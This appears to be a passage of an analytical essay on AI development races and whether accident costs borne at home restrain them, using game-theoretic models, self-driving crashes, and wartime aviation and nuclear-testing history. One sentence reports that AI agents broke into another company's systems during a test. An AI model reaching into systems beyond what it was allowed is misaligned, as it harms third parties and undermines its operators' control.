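This last point is weaker for AI accidents than for economic policy in general. If a national government stopped its states from competing through looser AI safety rules, and they offered developers tax breaks and cheap electricity instead, the public might lose money, but nobody would be hurt in an accident as a result.

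Revesz makes an exception for pollution that crosses state lines, since the polluting state then keeps the jobs and tax revenue without suffering the full harm. His case for leaving standards to the states therefore depends on the harm staying within the polluting state.

Where the effects of a safety standard stay local, local choice can have advantages. Oates's best example is drinking water, whose quality matters almost entirely to the people who drink it. He cites a study by Dinan, Cropper and Portney of the costs and benefits of a uniform American standard for certain radioactive contaminants. Treatment is far cheaper per household in a large water system than in a small one. Even with each avoided case of cancer valued at $10 million, the standard's costs exceeded its benefits by $650 or more a year for households on the smallest systems. A community that spends less on safety may therefore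 be responding to higher costs rather than joining a race to the bottom.

The evidence on what American states do is mixed. Oates points out that national emissions of soot and other particles had been falling since the late 1940s, well before the federal government took over air quality standards in 1970, and that 82 local air pollution programmes existed by 1956. He also cites Fredriksson and Millimet, who found that states spent more on cutting pollution when their neighbours' policies were strict but did not spend less when those policies were lax.

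The legal scholar Kirsten Engel objected in 1997 that there was little evidence that competition between states is efficient. In her survey of state environmental officials, which Oates cites, 88 percent said that concern about where industry would locate affected decisions in their state. Oates replies that such competition need not make standards too lax. More recently, Konisky and Woods examined 35 years of state enforcement of federal rules on surface mining and air pollution in *The Environmental Race to the Bottom, Revisited*. They found that states reacted to each other in the lopsided way that a race to the bottom would produce. For mining, the effect was stronger under Republican presidents.

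These findings may be compatible, because the researchers measured different things. Voters can see a published standard, but few know how often an inspector visits a mine. A government that wants to attract business without alarming its residents can keep the standard and enforce it less. The same could happen with AI safety rules, so strict laws alone would be poor evidence that local costs were restraining anyone.

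### Three car crashes

Self-driving and driver-assistance systems are a more direct test, since the harm from their accidents is plainly local.

In December 2016, California revoked the registrations of Uber's test cars because the company had no testing permit. Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, publicly welcomed the cars and contrasted his state's approach with California's regulation. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Eight days later, Ducey suspended Uber's testing in the state. Uber had already halted its tests everywhere, and in May it closed its Arizona programme and laid off about 300 people. It returned to public roads that December in Pittsburgh, with two employees in each car, and sold its self-driving unit in 2020.

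On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over. On 24 October, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, citing the danger to the public and what it called misrepresentations by the company. Cruise took its driverless cars off the road nationwide two days later. Its chief executive resigned in November, and the company cut about 900 jobs in December. A year later, GM stopped funding the robotaxi business after spending more than $10 billion on Cruise.

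The third crash happened in China, where carmakers were competing hard over driver assistance. In February 2025, BYD, the country's largest electric carmaker, said it would put such a system in nearly all its models at no extra charge. On 29 March, a Xiaomi SU7 hit a concrete barrier on an expressway in Anhui province, and three university students died. According to Xiaomi, the car's assistance system had been in control at 116 km/h until seconds before the impact. On 16 April, the industry ministry summoned dozens of carmakers and told them to stop advertising "autonomous" or "smart" driving and to get approval before sending new driver-assistance software to cars already on the road. In September, the ministry published draft mandatory standards, and Xiaomi recalled nearly 117,000 SU7s to fix their highway assistance software.

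Officials acted in less than four weeks in all three cases, which involved one death, one serious injury and three deaths respectively. They did so even though each government had reasons to want a successful industry. This is good evidence that a government responds to local harm when the victim is identifiable and the cause is clear.

The Cruise and Xiaomi cases are weaker evidence about what companies do when left alone. State and federal authorities fined Cruise only about $2.1 million, mostly for failing to disclose information to them. Losing its permits cost Cruise far more, and when GM gave up on the business, it also blamed growing competition and the expense of building it. Customers did little to restrain Xiaomi. Its shares fell after the crash, but it reported about 289,000 orders in the first hour after launching its next model in June.

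All of these actions also came after somebody had been hurt. The argument depends on people foreseeing the harm, and Arizona had as much reason to protect its pedestrians in 2016 as in 2018. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents, named the state's insufficient oversight and Uber's poor safety culture among the factors that contributed to Herzberg's death. Learning from accidents works fairly well if they are small and frequent, but a deployer whose first accident is a catastrophe has no earlier ones to learn from.

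In the Chinese case, the ministry could also slow down every carmaker selling in China at once, so Xiaomi could comply without falling behind BYD. Two states racing each other have no common regulator, so each has to decide alone whether reducing its local costs is worth the loss of speed.

### When a few firms compete for large profits

A government can choose to allow harm that it foresees and that falls entirely on its own country. Barrett (1994), in *Strategic Environmental-Policy and International-Trade*, shows that this can be rational when the country's firms compete in an international market with few sellers. The government may then set a weak standard, which Barrett defines as one where a little more pollution control would cost less than the damage it prevented.

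In a simple example, two countries each have one firm, and both firms sell the same product in a third country, where the price is 100 minus the total number of units they sell. Each unit costs 10 to make. A safety rule would raise that cost by 10 but prevent 11 of harm per unit, all of it in the firm's own country. Each firm chooses how much to produce, given what the other produces. The table gives the first country's profit minus its local harm.

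| | Rival keeps the rule | Rival waives the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Country keeps the rule | 711 | 544 |
| Country waives the rule | 744 | 570 |

The rule prevents more harm than it costs, but each country does better by waiving it, whatever the other does. If both waive it, each ends up with 570 instead of the 711 it would have had if both had kept it.

A government is tempted to waive the rule because the rival firm responds by producing less. Waiving the rule lowers the domestic firm's costs, so it produces more. Its competitor, expecting a lower price, cuts production from about 27 units to 23, and the country that waived the rule takes over some profitable business. If the competitor's production stayed the same, waiving the rule would reduce the country's gain from 711 to 654, and the government would keep the rule.

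The result reverses in some markets. If the firms sell somewhat different products and compete on price, a strict rule raises the home firm's costs and therefore its price. The rival can then raise its price too, which returns some of the lost customers to the home firm. A government may gain by making its rule stricter than the harm alone would justify.

Frontier AI involves some competition on quantity and some on price. Developers commit money to data centres long before they sell what those data centres produce, which is more like choosing a quantity, but they also cut prices to win customers from each other. It is hard to say which matters more, so Barrett's work does not establish that governments will weaken AI safety rules. It shows that they can have reason to do so even when all the harm falls within their own borders.

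Barrett adds that weak standards are an inefficient way to make a national industry more competitive, and that subsidies for exports or research do more. A government that wants its developers to win could therefore pay for computing power and keep its safety rules. It would be more likely to sacrifice the rules if it had little money, if trade agreements restricted subsidies, or if safety work slowed its developers in ways that money could not offset.

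### When each racer pays only its own bill

In his reply to the commenter, Dafoe agreed that harm to third parties can make a race much worse, but he argued that racers may take too much risk even when all of it falls on themselves. He was talking about safety work that does not itself help a racer win, so customers' willingness to pay for a safe car did not show that racers would do enough of it.

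His example was an all-pay auction, in which the highest bidder wins the prize but every bidder pays what it bid. When two bidders compete for a prize worth 100, neither can settle on a fixed bid. If one always bid 40, the other would bid 41, and the first would then want to bid 42. As the bids neared 100, the lower bidder would do better to bid nothing, but then the other could win with a bid of 1.

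The only stable outcome is for each bidder to choose an amount between 0 and 100 at random, with every amount equally likely. Against such a rival, a bid of b wins with probability b/100, so the expected winnings are 100 × b/100 = b. The bid also costs b, so any bid from 0 to 100 has an expected profit of zero. A higher bid would lose money, so neither bidder can gain by changing strategy. Each bids 50 on average, so together they spend an average of 100, the full value of the prize.

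Each bid can now represent the accident losses a racer expects from cutting safety to go faster. The harm occurs entirely at home, and the racer foresees and bears all of it. On average, the two racers together still lose as much in accidents as the winner gains. If both had stayed safe and tossed a coin for the prize, each would have been 50 better off in expectation.

The commenter was right that competition causes trouble through costs to others, but in a race those others include the rival. A racer that speeds up harms its rival even when its accidents harm only itself, because whatever raises its own chance of winning lowers the rival's chance by the same amount, and it has no reason to count that loss.

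Higher local costs still reduce accidents in this auction. Suppose accidents become twice as expensive for the racer that causes them, perhaps because courts start to award full damages. Each racer is willing to lose as much as before, so it now takes half as much risk. The racers will have half as many accidents on average, at the same total cost to them. A government trying to protect its residents would count this as a success, although the racers would be no better off.

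The auction is also an extreme kind of race, because the slightest lead wins everything. Dafoe describes competitive pressure as how much a racer's chance of winning rises when it invests more in winning. The pressure is low if luck decides the outcome or if one side is so far ahead that extra effort makes no difference. It is highest when the racers are nearly even, although some may then drop out because they can't keep up.

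In a milder contest, where each bidder's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending, two bidders competing for a prize of 100 will spend 25 each. Together they waste half of the prize instead of all of it, and each can expect to gain 25, so both have good reason to enter a race that endangers only themselves.

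## A race worked through with the cost at home, abroad and on everyone

In the auction, each racer bears the harm from its own accidents and nobody else's. A slightly larger game can show what happens when the rival bears part of that harm. The game is an invented illustration with round numbers, not a published model.

### The rules

Two racers each choose once between being careful and being fast, without seeing the other's choice. If they choose the same, each wins half the time. A fast racer beats a careful one with probability w, which lies between ½ and 1. The stakes, S, are how much better winning is than losing for a racer.

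Only the winner deploys its system. A careful winner causes no accidents. A fast winner expects accidents that cost a to itself and b to its rival. If losing to a careful rival counts as zero, the racers can expect the following:

- If both are careful, each expects S/2.
- If only one is fast, it expects w(S − a), and its careful rival expects (1 − w)S − wb.
- If both are fast, each expects ½(S − a − b).

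Subtracting what a racer gets by being careful from what it gets by being fast gives its gain from speed:

- Against a careful rival, the gain is w(S − a) − ½S, which simplifies to (w − ½)S − wa.
- Against a fast rival, it is ½(S − a − b) − [(1 − w)S − wb], which simplifies to (w − ½)(S + b) − ½a.

Going fast raises a racer's chance of winning by w − ½ whether its rival is careful or fast. The harm an accident does to the other racer, b, does not affect the choice when the rival is careful, because a selfish racer ignores the damage it does to others and a careful rival does none. When the rival is fast, b makes speed more attractive, because winning also protects the racer from the accidents its rival could cause by winning.

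The table sets w at 0.75, so a fast racer wins three races in four against a careful one.

| Case | S | a | b | Gain from speed if rival is careful | Gain from speed if rival is fast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 150 | 100 | 0 | −37.5 | −12.5 | Both careful |
| Moved abroad | 150 | 20 | 80 | +22.5 | +47.5 | Both fast |
| Common | 150 | 100 | 100 | −37.5 | +12.5 | Either can hold |
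| Local, high stakes | 350 | 100 | 0 | +12.5 | +37.5 | Both fast |

### Harm that stays at home

When all the harm is local and the stakes are 150, each racer does better by being careful, whatever its rival does. So both are careful, and each has an expected payoff of 75.

The risk of an accident deters a racer less when its rival is fast. An accident costs just as much, but only winners have accidents, and a fast racer wins less often against a fast rival than against a careful one. Going fast is the better choice against a fast rival once the stakes, S, pass 200, but against a careful rival only once S passes 300. Between those values, two careful racers would both stay careful and two fast ones would both stay fast. So even when accident costs are local, a racer's best choice can depend on what its rival does.

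The racer's own cost, a, can be much smaller than the local cost. CrowdStrike's faulty update cost it about 2 percent of what large American companies are estimated to have lost. If a developer caused 100 of harm in its home country and paid for only 2 of it, it would gain about 36 by going fast, whatever its rival did. If its government counted the whole 100, it would want the developer to be careful.

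### The same harm moved abroad

Suppose a fast winner still causes 100 of harm, but 80 of it falls on the rival. Each racer now does better by going fast whatever the other does, so both go fast and each expects 25 instead of 75.

Two fast racers would also expect 25 each if all the harm were local. Moving the harm abroad removes most of each racer's reason to hold back, even though it makes the race no more destructive. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off than if they cooperated.

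A racer gains 47.5 from speed against a fast rival, and 20 of that comes from the harm it avoids by winning. This motive could keep a race going even if S were zero and there were nothing to win. A careful racer facing a fast rival would then expect to lose 60 to the rival's accidents, while two fast racers would each expect to lose 50, so each would go fast just to stop the other from deploying. Both could be careful and lose nothing, but only if each trusted the other.

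The loss of 80 could instead fall on a country outside the race. Both racers would still go fast, and each would expect 65 instead of the 75 it would expect if both were careful. They would lose so little by racing that they would have little reason to negotiate, while the third country would lose 80 whoever won.

If the stakes are 150 and the winner and its rival share 100 of harm, both racers are sure to be careful only if more than five-sixths of the harm falls on the winner. If the winner's share is between half and five-sixths, the race can end up with both careful or both going fast. If it is less than half, both go fast.

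### Harm that strikes both racers

In the common case, a fast winner's accidents do 100 in harm to each racer, so the total harm is twice as large as before. A racer facing a careful rival has the same reason to be careful as in the local case, because its own accidents would harm it just as much. But if the rival is fast, being careful no longer keeps the racer safe, and it does better by trying to win.

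Two outcomes are therefore stable. If both are careful, each expects 75 and would do worse by speeding up. If both are fast, each expects −25, which is worse than losing the race to a careful rival, but neither can do better by slowing down alone. Tan's model of shared catastrophic risk has a comparable region in which players race to deploy early even though they expect an overall loss.

The outcome depends on what the racers believe about each other. With these numbers, a racer should be careful unless it thinks its rival is more than 75 percent likely to be fast. If w were 1, a fast rival would cause the accident whenever the racer held back, so the shared loss would not affect the racer's decision.

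*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) finds that the same two firms can pause at one time and race at another. In its model, a disaster ends both firms' profits and becomes more likely the further their technology gets ahead of what safety research can handle. When the firms are level with each other, both pause if the technology is slightly ahead of safety research, but race if it is far ahead.

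### Harm at home with higher stakes

The last case in the table has the same accidents as the first, with all the harm local again, and differs only in its stakes, which are 350 instead of 150. Enmity alone could account for the increase, without a larger prize, if each racer now sees a rival's victory as a disaster.

Both go fast, and each expects 125 instead of the 175 it would expect if both were careful. The difference of 50 is the expected cost of its own accidents. As in the all-pay auction, the racers know about this cost and accept it, because either one would end up with less if it alone were careful. Both would benefit from an agreement to be careful, but each would gain 12.5 by secretly breaking it.

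The next table gives the stakes at which each outcome occurs, with w still at 0.75.

| Where a fast winner's harm falls | Both are careful | Either can hold | Both go fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 on the winner | S below 200 | 200 to 300 | Above 300 |
| 20 on the winner, 80 on the rival | Never certain | Below 60 | Above 60 |
| 20 on the winner, 80 on a third country | Below 40 | 40 to 60 | Above 60 |
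| 100 on each racer | Below 100 | 100 to 300 | Above 300 |

When the harm from an accident falls at home, racers hold back over the widest range of stakes. When it falls on everyone, the upper limit of that range is the same, but mutual care becomes uncertain once the stakes reach 100 rather than 200. When most of it falls abroad, even modest stakes are enough for a race.

### Two assumptions that matter

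These limits depend on how much speed helps. If w were only 0.6, racers with stakes of 350 would be worse off going fast whatever the other did, so both would be careful. If w were 1, even stakes of 150 could produce a race when costs are purely local, since each racer would gain 25 by going fast against a fast rival.

The rule that only the winner has accidents matters even more. If every fast racer had them, whether it won or lost, the gain from speed would be (w − ½)S − a, whatever the rival did. With a at 100, a race would start only if the stakes were above 400, so racers with stakes of 350 would be careful. The rival's accidents would also no longer affect the decision, because beating a fast rival would not prevent them.

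The original rule suits a race for a decisive advantage, in which the winner can stop the loser from deploying. It fits commercial AI less well. Companies in second and third place also sell their systems, and harm can occur before anyone wins, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. For companies, the game therefore probably overstates how much winning protects a racer. It also probably understates how much local costs encourage restraint, at least if the companies pay for them.

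### A published model of private risk

*To regulate or not* also models when racers will risk harm to themselves, but its race takes many steps. Racers need W steps to reach a prize B. At each step, they share a small income from their unfinished products, in proportion to their speed. A racer that is always unsafe has a disaster with probability p, in which case it loses everything it has earned, including the prize. A racer that is unsafe half the time has half that risk.

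Racers in this model belong to a simulated population, usually of 100, and tend to imitate others who have earned more rather than work out their best choice. Some are always safe, some are always unsafe, and others start safe and then copy their rival's last move. The model's prediction is the mix of behaviour that imitating higher earners produces over a long time.

If the prize is close and much larger than the income along the way, only the prize matters. An unsafe racer moves at speed s, so it finishes in W/s steps instead of W. The model measures payoffs per step, which means that a prize won sooner counts for more. With the payoff of two safe racers set at 1 each, the other payoffs are:

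- A safe racer facing an unsafe one gets 0, because it loses the prize.
- An unsafe racer facing a safe one wins the whole prize, s times as quickly, if it avoids disaster. Its payoff is 2s(1 − p).
- Two unsafe racers share the prize and get s(1 − p) each.

The racers do better as a group by being safe if 1 > s(1 − p), or p > 1 − 1/s. Copying favours safety when safe play does better on average against a rival equally likely to be safe or unsafe. This condition is stricter, requiring 1 + 0 > 2s(1 − p) + s(1 − p), or p > 1 − 1/(3s).

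Between these two values of p, unsafe play spreads even though every racer would gain if all were safe. At a speed advantage of 1.5, the values are 33 and 78 percent. If p is 60 percent, two safe racers get 1 each and two unsafe ones get 0.6 each. But an unsafe racer gets 1.2 against a safe one, so safety does not last. If p is 70 percent, an unsafe racer gets only 0.9 against a safe one, so neither of two safe racers would gain by switching. Unsafe play still spreads through the population, because a safe racer gets nothing against an unsafe one.

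When the chance of disaster is below 33 percent, the racers are better off being unsafe, because they get the prize sooner and the risk is worth taking. The paper calls this the innovation zone and warns that regulation there could reduce welfare. But it measures welfare as the racers' average payoff, so a technology with a 30 percent chance of disaster would fall in this zone even if the disaster killed people living near the laboratory. The 33 percent limit therefore doesn't show how much risk a government should allow.

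More teams make the zone larger, because a larger group is more likely to include at least one unsafe team, which takes the prize from the rest. With five teams instead of two, the zone runs from 33 to 94 percent.

The pattern of competition can reduce unsafe play. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) simulated the same race on networks where each racer competes only with its neighbours. When every racer had the same number of neighbours, the results barely changed. When a few racers had many competitors and most had few, unsafe play fell under almost all conditions. Frontier AI probably resembles the even network more, since a handful of developers all compete with one another.

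### Why sharing the disaster changes so little

The supplement to *To regulate or not* also covers the case where an unsafe racer's disaster takes some or all of its safe rival's payoff. The zone of 33 to 78 percent does not move, because a safe racer facing an unsafe one has already lost the prize and can lose only its income from the earlier steps. When the prize is close, that income is too small to affect anyone's choice.

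Where harm falls can still matter, because this result comes from a model in which a disaster can take away only a racer's winnings. In reality, a country that loses a race can also lose its power grid or many of its people in the winner's accident. The two-racer game allows for such losses, and in that game the harm to the rival affects the outcome.

The same limit may understate the effect of local costs. Suppose a disaster also destroyed something else the unsafe racer owned, worth as much as the whole prize. The zone at s = 1.5 would then run from 11 to 33 percent. At a risk of 60 percent, where the original model predicts unsafe play, the racers would choose safety.

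The supplement also assumes that an unsafe racer's chance of losing everything stays at p when its rival is unsafe too. If each could independently cause a disaster that ruined both, two unsafe racers would keep their winnings only with probability (1 − p)², and the zone would run from about 18 to 71 percent. Sharing the harm would make racing worse for the group over a wider range of risks, but it would also make racers somewhat more willing to be safe when the risk is high.

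When the prize is very far away, racers earn most of their income from each step, and sharing the disaster makes a difference even in the original model. A safe racer that meets an unsafe one still earns something, and safety is worth less to it if its rival's disaster can take those earnings away. With the paper's usual figures and no inspections, copying favours always-safe racers over always-unsafe ones once p is above 64 percent, if each racer suffers only its own disasters. If a disaster takes everything from both racers, p has to be above 74 percent.

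### People playing the game

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, pairs of people played a version of this race online. The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 percent, one value for each of the model's three zones. A race lasted at least five rounds, and the prize was 100 units of play money. Only a winner or a tied player could suffer a setback, which wiped out all of that player's earnings from the race.

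The rules give the following average payoffs to players who make the same choice in every round.

| Maximum risk | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe against safe | Safe against unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 |

At 60 and 90 percent, two players earn far more if both stay safe than if both race. But a player who expects its rival to be unsafe does slightly better by being unsafe too, even at 90 percent, because a safe player almost certainly loses the prize to an unsafe one.

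The researchers found no significant difference in how safely people behaved at 60 percent and at 90 percent, though they had expected safer behavior at 90. The game's evolutionary benchmark predicts that unsafe play will fall from 98 percent of choices at the lower level to 2 percent at the higher one, according to *Humans Are More Diverse*, which compares these players with language models. In all three versions combined, people chose the unsafe option 56 percent of the time over the first five rounds.

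The best predictor of an unsafe choice was the rival having just made one. Players who had fallen behind were also more likely to choose unsafely, while a player's general appetite for risk predicted little. These patterns fit the payoffs, since safety is worth much less against an unsafe rival. But the researchers looked for them only after their planned tests had failed, and the analysis does not show that one player's move caused the next.

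The experiment is evidence that people can ignore large changes in a risk that only they bear. It is a weak test of whether real local costs restrain racers, because nobody could lose more than they had earned in the game. A company that risks bankruptcy, or a government that risks the lives of its citizens, has much more to lose.

Among language models playing the same game, the average rate of unsafe play over the first five rounds ranged from 17 percent for one model to 83 percent for another. In a separate check, a small model recalled the rules almost perfectly but often lost track of the state of the race, so these results are weak evidence of how incentives would affect a capable decision-maker.

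### States that can wait

Unlike the racers in these games, states in *Safety Not Guaranteed* can delay deploying their systems until they understand them better. The paper is a November 2022 draft marked preliminary, and it does not seem to have appeared in a journal since.

Each state's knowledge is at level 1, 2 or 3, and it may rise by one level each period. A state at level 3 has mastered the technology and can use it to win safely. Deploying at level 1 or 2 always risks disaster, but a state at level 2 can choose a weaker, safer version, while a state at level 1 cannot. If both states deploy, the one with the more capable version gets the first chance to win or to cause a disaster.

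A state gets 0 if it wins, −e if it loses and −1 if there is a disaster. The number e measures enmity and lies between 0 and 1, so a disaster is always worse than losing. States may still risk a disaster to avoid losing, because losing can be much more likely.

Suppose that two states are tied at level 2 and enmity is 0.3. If both wait for level 3, each has an even chance of losing, so its expected payoff is −0.15. If one state instead deploys the weaker version, there is a 50 percent chance that the race ends at once, by victory or disaster. That state therefore has a 50 percent chance of escaping the expected loss of 0.15, a benefit of 0.075. Deploying is worthwhile if the chance of disaster is below 7.5 percent. With enmity at 0.6, the state would accept a risk of up to 15 percent.

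Harm to the rival does not affect this calculation, so a state facing a patient rival makes the same choice whether the disaster would harm it alone or both states, as long as its own loss is the same. This also holds in the two-racer game, where b does not affect a racer whose rival is careful.

### Laggards and safer technology

The draft has two main results, one about who takes the risks and the other about what happens when the technology becomes safer. The first is that a state that is behind may be more dangerous than one that has caught up. If enmity is high and a crude version of the technology has a fair chance of working, the trailing state will deploy it, since it may not get another chance to win. If it caught up, it could deploy something equally capable that it understands better, and the risk of disaster would fall. But if enmity is lower or the crude version is nearly useless,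 the trailing state waits, and catching up makes the race more dangerous.

Safety improvements can also increase the total risk. In one example, one state is a level ahead and enmity is 0.3. If the most capable versions carry a disaster risk above about 20 percent, neither state deploys while one is ahead, and both deploy only the weaker version if they tie. If the risk falls below about 17 percent, both deploy their most capable version at every stage. Researchers who cut the risk from 21 to 16 percent would therefore make a disaster more likely overall.

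This effect, known as risk compensation, can occur even when accidents don't harm the rival. In the two-racer game with local costs and stakes of 150, both racers are careful when a fast winner expects to lose 100. If safety research cut that loss to 40, each racer would do better by going fast, whatever the other did. Both would then go fast, which would introduce accidents into a race that had none, and each would expect 55 instead of 75.

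Modeling Cooperation, a group that built an interactive version of a related model with Robert Trager, who co-wrote the draft, considers an outright increase in risk possible in the model but highly unlikely in practice. The group notes that people who use seat belts or bicycle helmets usually cancel out only part of the benefit by taking more risk, but that competition between AI companies can cancel out the whole benefit of safety research. It also finds that safety research helps most when companies are already going as fast as they can, because they cannot respond by speeding up.

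### When only the deploying state suffers

The draft then changes the model so that a disaster harms mainly the state that caused it. This removes one reason for the leader to deploy early, which was to end the race before a reckless laggard could cause a disaster that harmed them both. The same motive disappears in the two-racer game when b is zero.

The main results still hold after the change. Laggards can be more dangerous than states that have caught up, and safety improvements can increase the risk. These results are less well supported than in the shared version, because the draft relies on numerical examples where the original model has proofs.

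In this model, states still race when accident costs are local because each suffers if its rival wins. Each can limit its own accidents by waiting, but waiting gives the other more time to win. If enmity is high enough, both accept risks to their own people that they would avoid if each could trust the other to wait.

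## When local costs have failed to restrain a race

Real governments have also accepted deaths among their own people to keep up with a rival. Some knew people would die and thought winning was worth it. Others ignored the victims, hid the deaths, or convinced themselves that nobody would die. Companies can also avoid paying for all the damage they cause by going bankrupt first.

### High stakes in the air

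In the two-racer game, raising the stakes from 150 to 350 made both racers go fast even though all the harm stayed at home. American military flying in the Second World War may be the largest real example. Between December 1941 and August 1945, the US Army Air Forces lost 14,903 people and 13,873 aircraft in accidents inside the continental United States, according to Novell, who takes the figures from the service's statistical digest. Mireles (2024), in *Fatal Army Air Forces Aviation Accidents in the United States, 1941-1945*, counts slightly more deaths, over 15,530 in 6,350 fatal accidents. The usual figure of about 15,000 deaths is therefore about right for the Army's aircraft but leaves out the Navy's.

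That is about 11 deaths a day for almost four years. Tillman (2011) adds that the service lost 22,948 aircraft on combat missions overseas, so it lost six aircraft in accidents at home for every ten it lost in combat. Mireles puts the number lost at home at only about 7,100, perhaps because he studied fatal crashes. During the war, the government released figures, reported in TIME's *Army & Navy* column, showing that deaths among student pilots had risen from 13 to 20 per 1,000, so secrecy does not explain why the training went on.

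The Army still cared about safety, though. In the first eight months of 1942, its accident rate per hour flown was slightly lower than the average for the 1930s, and its fatality rate was only slightly higher. According to TIME, experienced airmen had expected the rush to make flying far more dangerous. High stakes seem to have affected how much the Army flew more than how carefully it flew. A country in less of a hurry could have trained fewer pilots, and fewer would have died. But with every crash, the Army also lost a plane and often a crew it needed for the war, so commanders had a reason to prevent accidents even if they cared only about winning.

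Some of the deaths did not even bring a gain in speed. Bohn (2013), in *Not flying by the book*, argues that air forces lost many lives because they were slow to make pilots follow standard procedures. Experienced pilots preferred to rely on their own skill and judgement, and the British air force and the US Navy were slow to change. New German pilots averaged more than one accident each per year, partly because of outdated methods. Better procedures would have helped all of these forces to fight, so the stakes alone cannot explain the delay. As early as the First World War, the Army Air Service was the only branch of the American military in which more men died violently outside combat than in it, according to *Quite Young Limbs That Bled*.

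In the nuclear arms race that followed, the Army suggested that the acceptable chance of a small atomic bomb exploding by accident in the United States could be as high as 1 in 125 a year. For the largest hydrogen bombs, it suggested 1 in 100,000. At 1 in 125 a year, the chance of at least one explosion within ten years is about 8 percent.

High stakes stop outweighing local harm if the rivalry eases, or if accidents destroy so much of what a racer needs that going faster no longer helps it win. A developer has this second reason to slow down when its agents wreck its own computing cluster, but not when they damage a stranger's servers.

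### Fallout at home

A government can also discount harm to its own residents if those residents don't know the government is hurting them. Nuclear fallout is an accident only in a loose sense, because officials knew their tests would release radioactive material, though they did not intend to hurt anyone with it.

After the Second World War, the United States first tested its nuclear bombs on Pacific atolls. Then the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, and the Korean War tied up the ships and aircraft that supplied the Pacific tests. To avoid delays in its race with the Soviet Union, the Truman administration opened a test site in Nevada, close to its weapons laboratories, which moved the danger closer to the American public.

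Meyers (2021), in *Some Unintended Fallout from Defense Policy*, describes how explosions near the ground threw radioactive soil high into the air, where winds carried it across the country until rain washed it down. Cows ate the contaminated grass, and families drank the milk within days. People in the Midwest and the Northeast could receive a heavy dose without knowing that a test had taken place. People near the site were told in a flyer to expect no danger outside the bombing range. Government records requested later showed that test officials had known of a risk to public health and that the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the programme, had tried to suppress medical studies.

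To estimate the deaths, Meyers found the year each American county first received more than a set amount of radioactive iodine. He then compared the change in death rates there with the change in counties that had not yet reached that level. After the heavy fallout, the rate rose by about 0.29 deaths per 1,000 people a year, or 3 percent of the average. Deaths from car crashes, influenza and pneumonia did not rise significantly, which makes a general decline in health a less likely explanation. His second method used each county's average fallout over five-year periods.

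Meyers's results are much higher than those of earlier researchers. He cites work by Simon and Bouville that attributes about 49,000 cases of thyroid cancer and up to 12,000 deaths from other cancers to the Nevada tests. IEER, an American research institute, assumes that 5 percent of about 50,000 thyroid cases were fatal, which gives about 2,500 deaths. Meyers's estimates also changed between drafts. An earlier version covered 1951 to 1973, according to a Quartz article quoted in beSpacific's *US nuclear tests killed far more civilians than we knew*.

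| Estimate | Deaths from all causes | Deaths from cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Meyers's earlier version | 340,000 to 690,000 | Not given separately |
| 2021 draft, before and after heavy fallout | About 360,000 | About 81,000 |
| 2021 draft, five-year averages | About 88,000 to 280,000 | About 21,000 to 59,000 |
| Simon and Bouville | No estimate | Up to 12,000, plus fatal thyroid cases |

The main reason for doubt is that cancer, the best-established risk of low doses, accounts for less than a quarter of the extra deaths in the before-and-after comparison. Radiation can also damage the heart and the immune system, but deaths from such damage are harder to establish on this scale. Nearly every county in the sample eventually received heavy fallout, so Meyers mostly compared places that received it early with places that received it late. Since the rise is only 3 percent, a small difference in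 ageing or migration between those places could greatly change the total. The Nevada tests very probably killed thousands of Americans and may have killed hundreds of thousands.

Concern about local harm influenced where the government tested its bombs, but it did not stop the tests. Meyers used an air pollution model to rank about 3,100 counties by how much pollution they would send to people elsewhere, and the Nevada site ranked 39th cleanest. Alamogordo in New Mexico would have exposed people to about 2.2 times as much, and a site in Utah to about 4 times as much. Planners had rejected both because they were too close to cities. They also kept the largest bombs for the Pacific. The Nevada tests from 1951 to 1958 had a combined yield of about 992 kilotons, while one Pacific test in 1954 had a yield of about 15,000.

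The government paid little of the cost even afterwards. By 2015, it had paid about $2 billion to people harmed by the weapons programme, including its workers. Only people who had lived in one of 22 counties could claim as neighbours of the Nevada site. Meyers values the lives lost at between $448 billion and $3.3 trillion, so the payments were less than 0.5 percent of his lowest estimate.

The Soviet Union also tested nuclear weapons on its own territory, at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. In 1956, fallout from one test hospitalized more than 600 people in Ust-Kamenogorsk with radiation sickness. Doctors then monitored people in the region from a clinic that officially treated brucellosis, a disease caught from livestock. China tested above ground in Xinjiang from 1964 to 1980 and has published little about the health of people nearby. Many people near the two sites belonged to ethnic minorities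 with little influence in Moscow or Beijing.

Victims are harder to ignore when they can find out what happened and organise. In February 1989, when Soviet citizens had more freedom to protest, an underground nuclear test at Semipalatinsk leaked radioactive gas. The Kazakh poet Olzhas Suleimenov started a mass movement against the site, and the last test there took place that October.

### Castle Bravo and the test ban

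On 1 March 1954, a large US nuclear test called Castle Bravo spread fallout over people outside the United States. The test took place at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands, which the United States governed on behalf of the United Nations but whose people had no vote in US elections. The fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon, with 23 men on board, one of whom died that September. In April 1954, the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to testing, and more than 30 million Japanese people signed petitions against nuclear weapons.

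Nine years later, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which ended their tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Castle Bravo probably did more to start the campaign for a ban than to bring about the treaty. The three countries stopped testing in late 1958, but the Soviet Union resumed in 1961 and that October exploded the largest bomb ever built. Protest abroad had not been enough to restrain either superpower.

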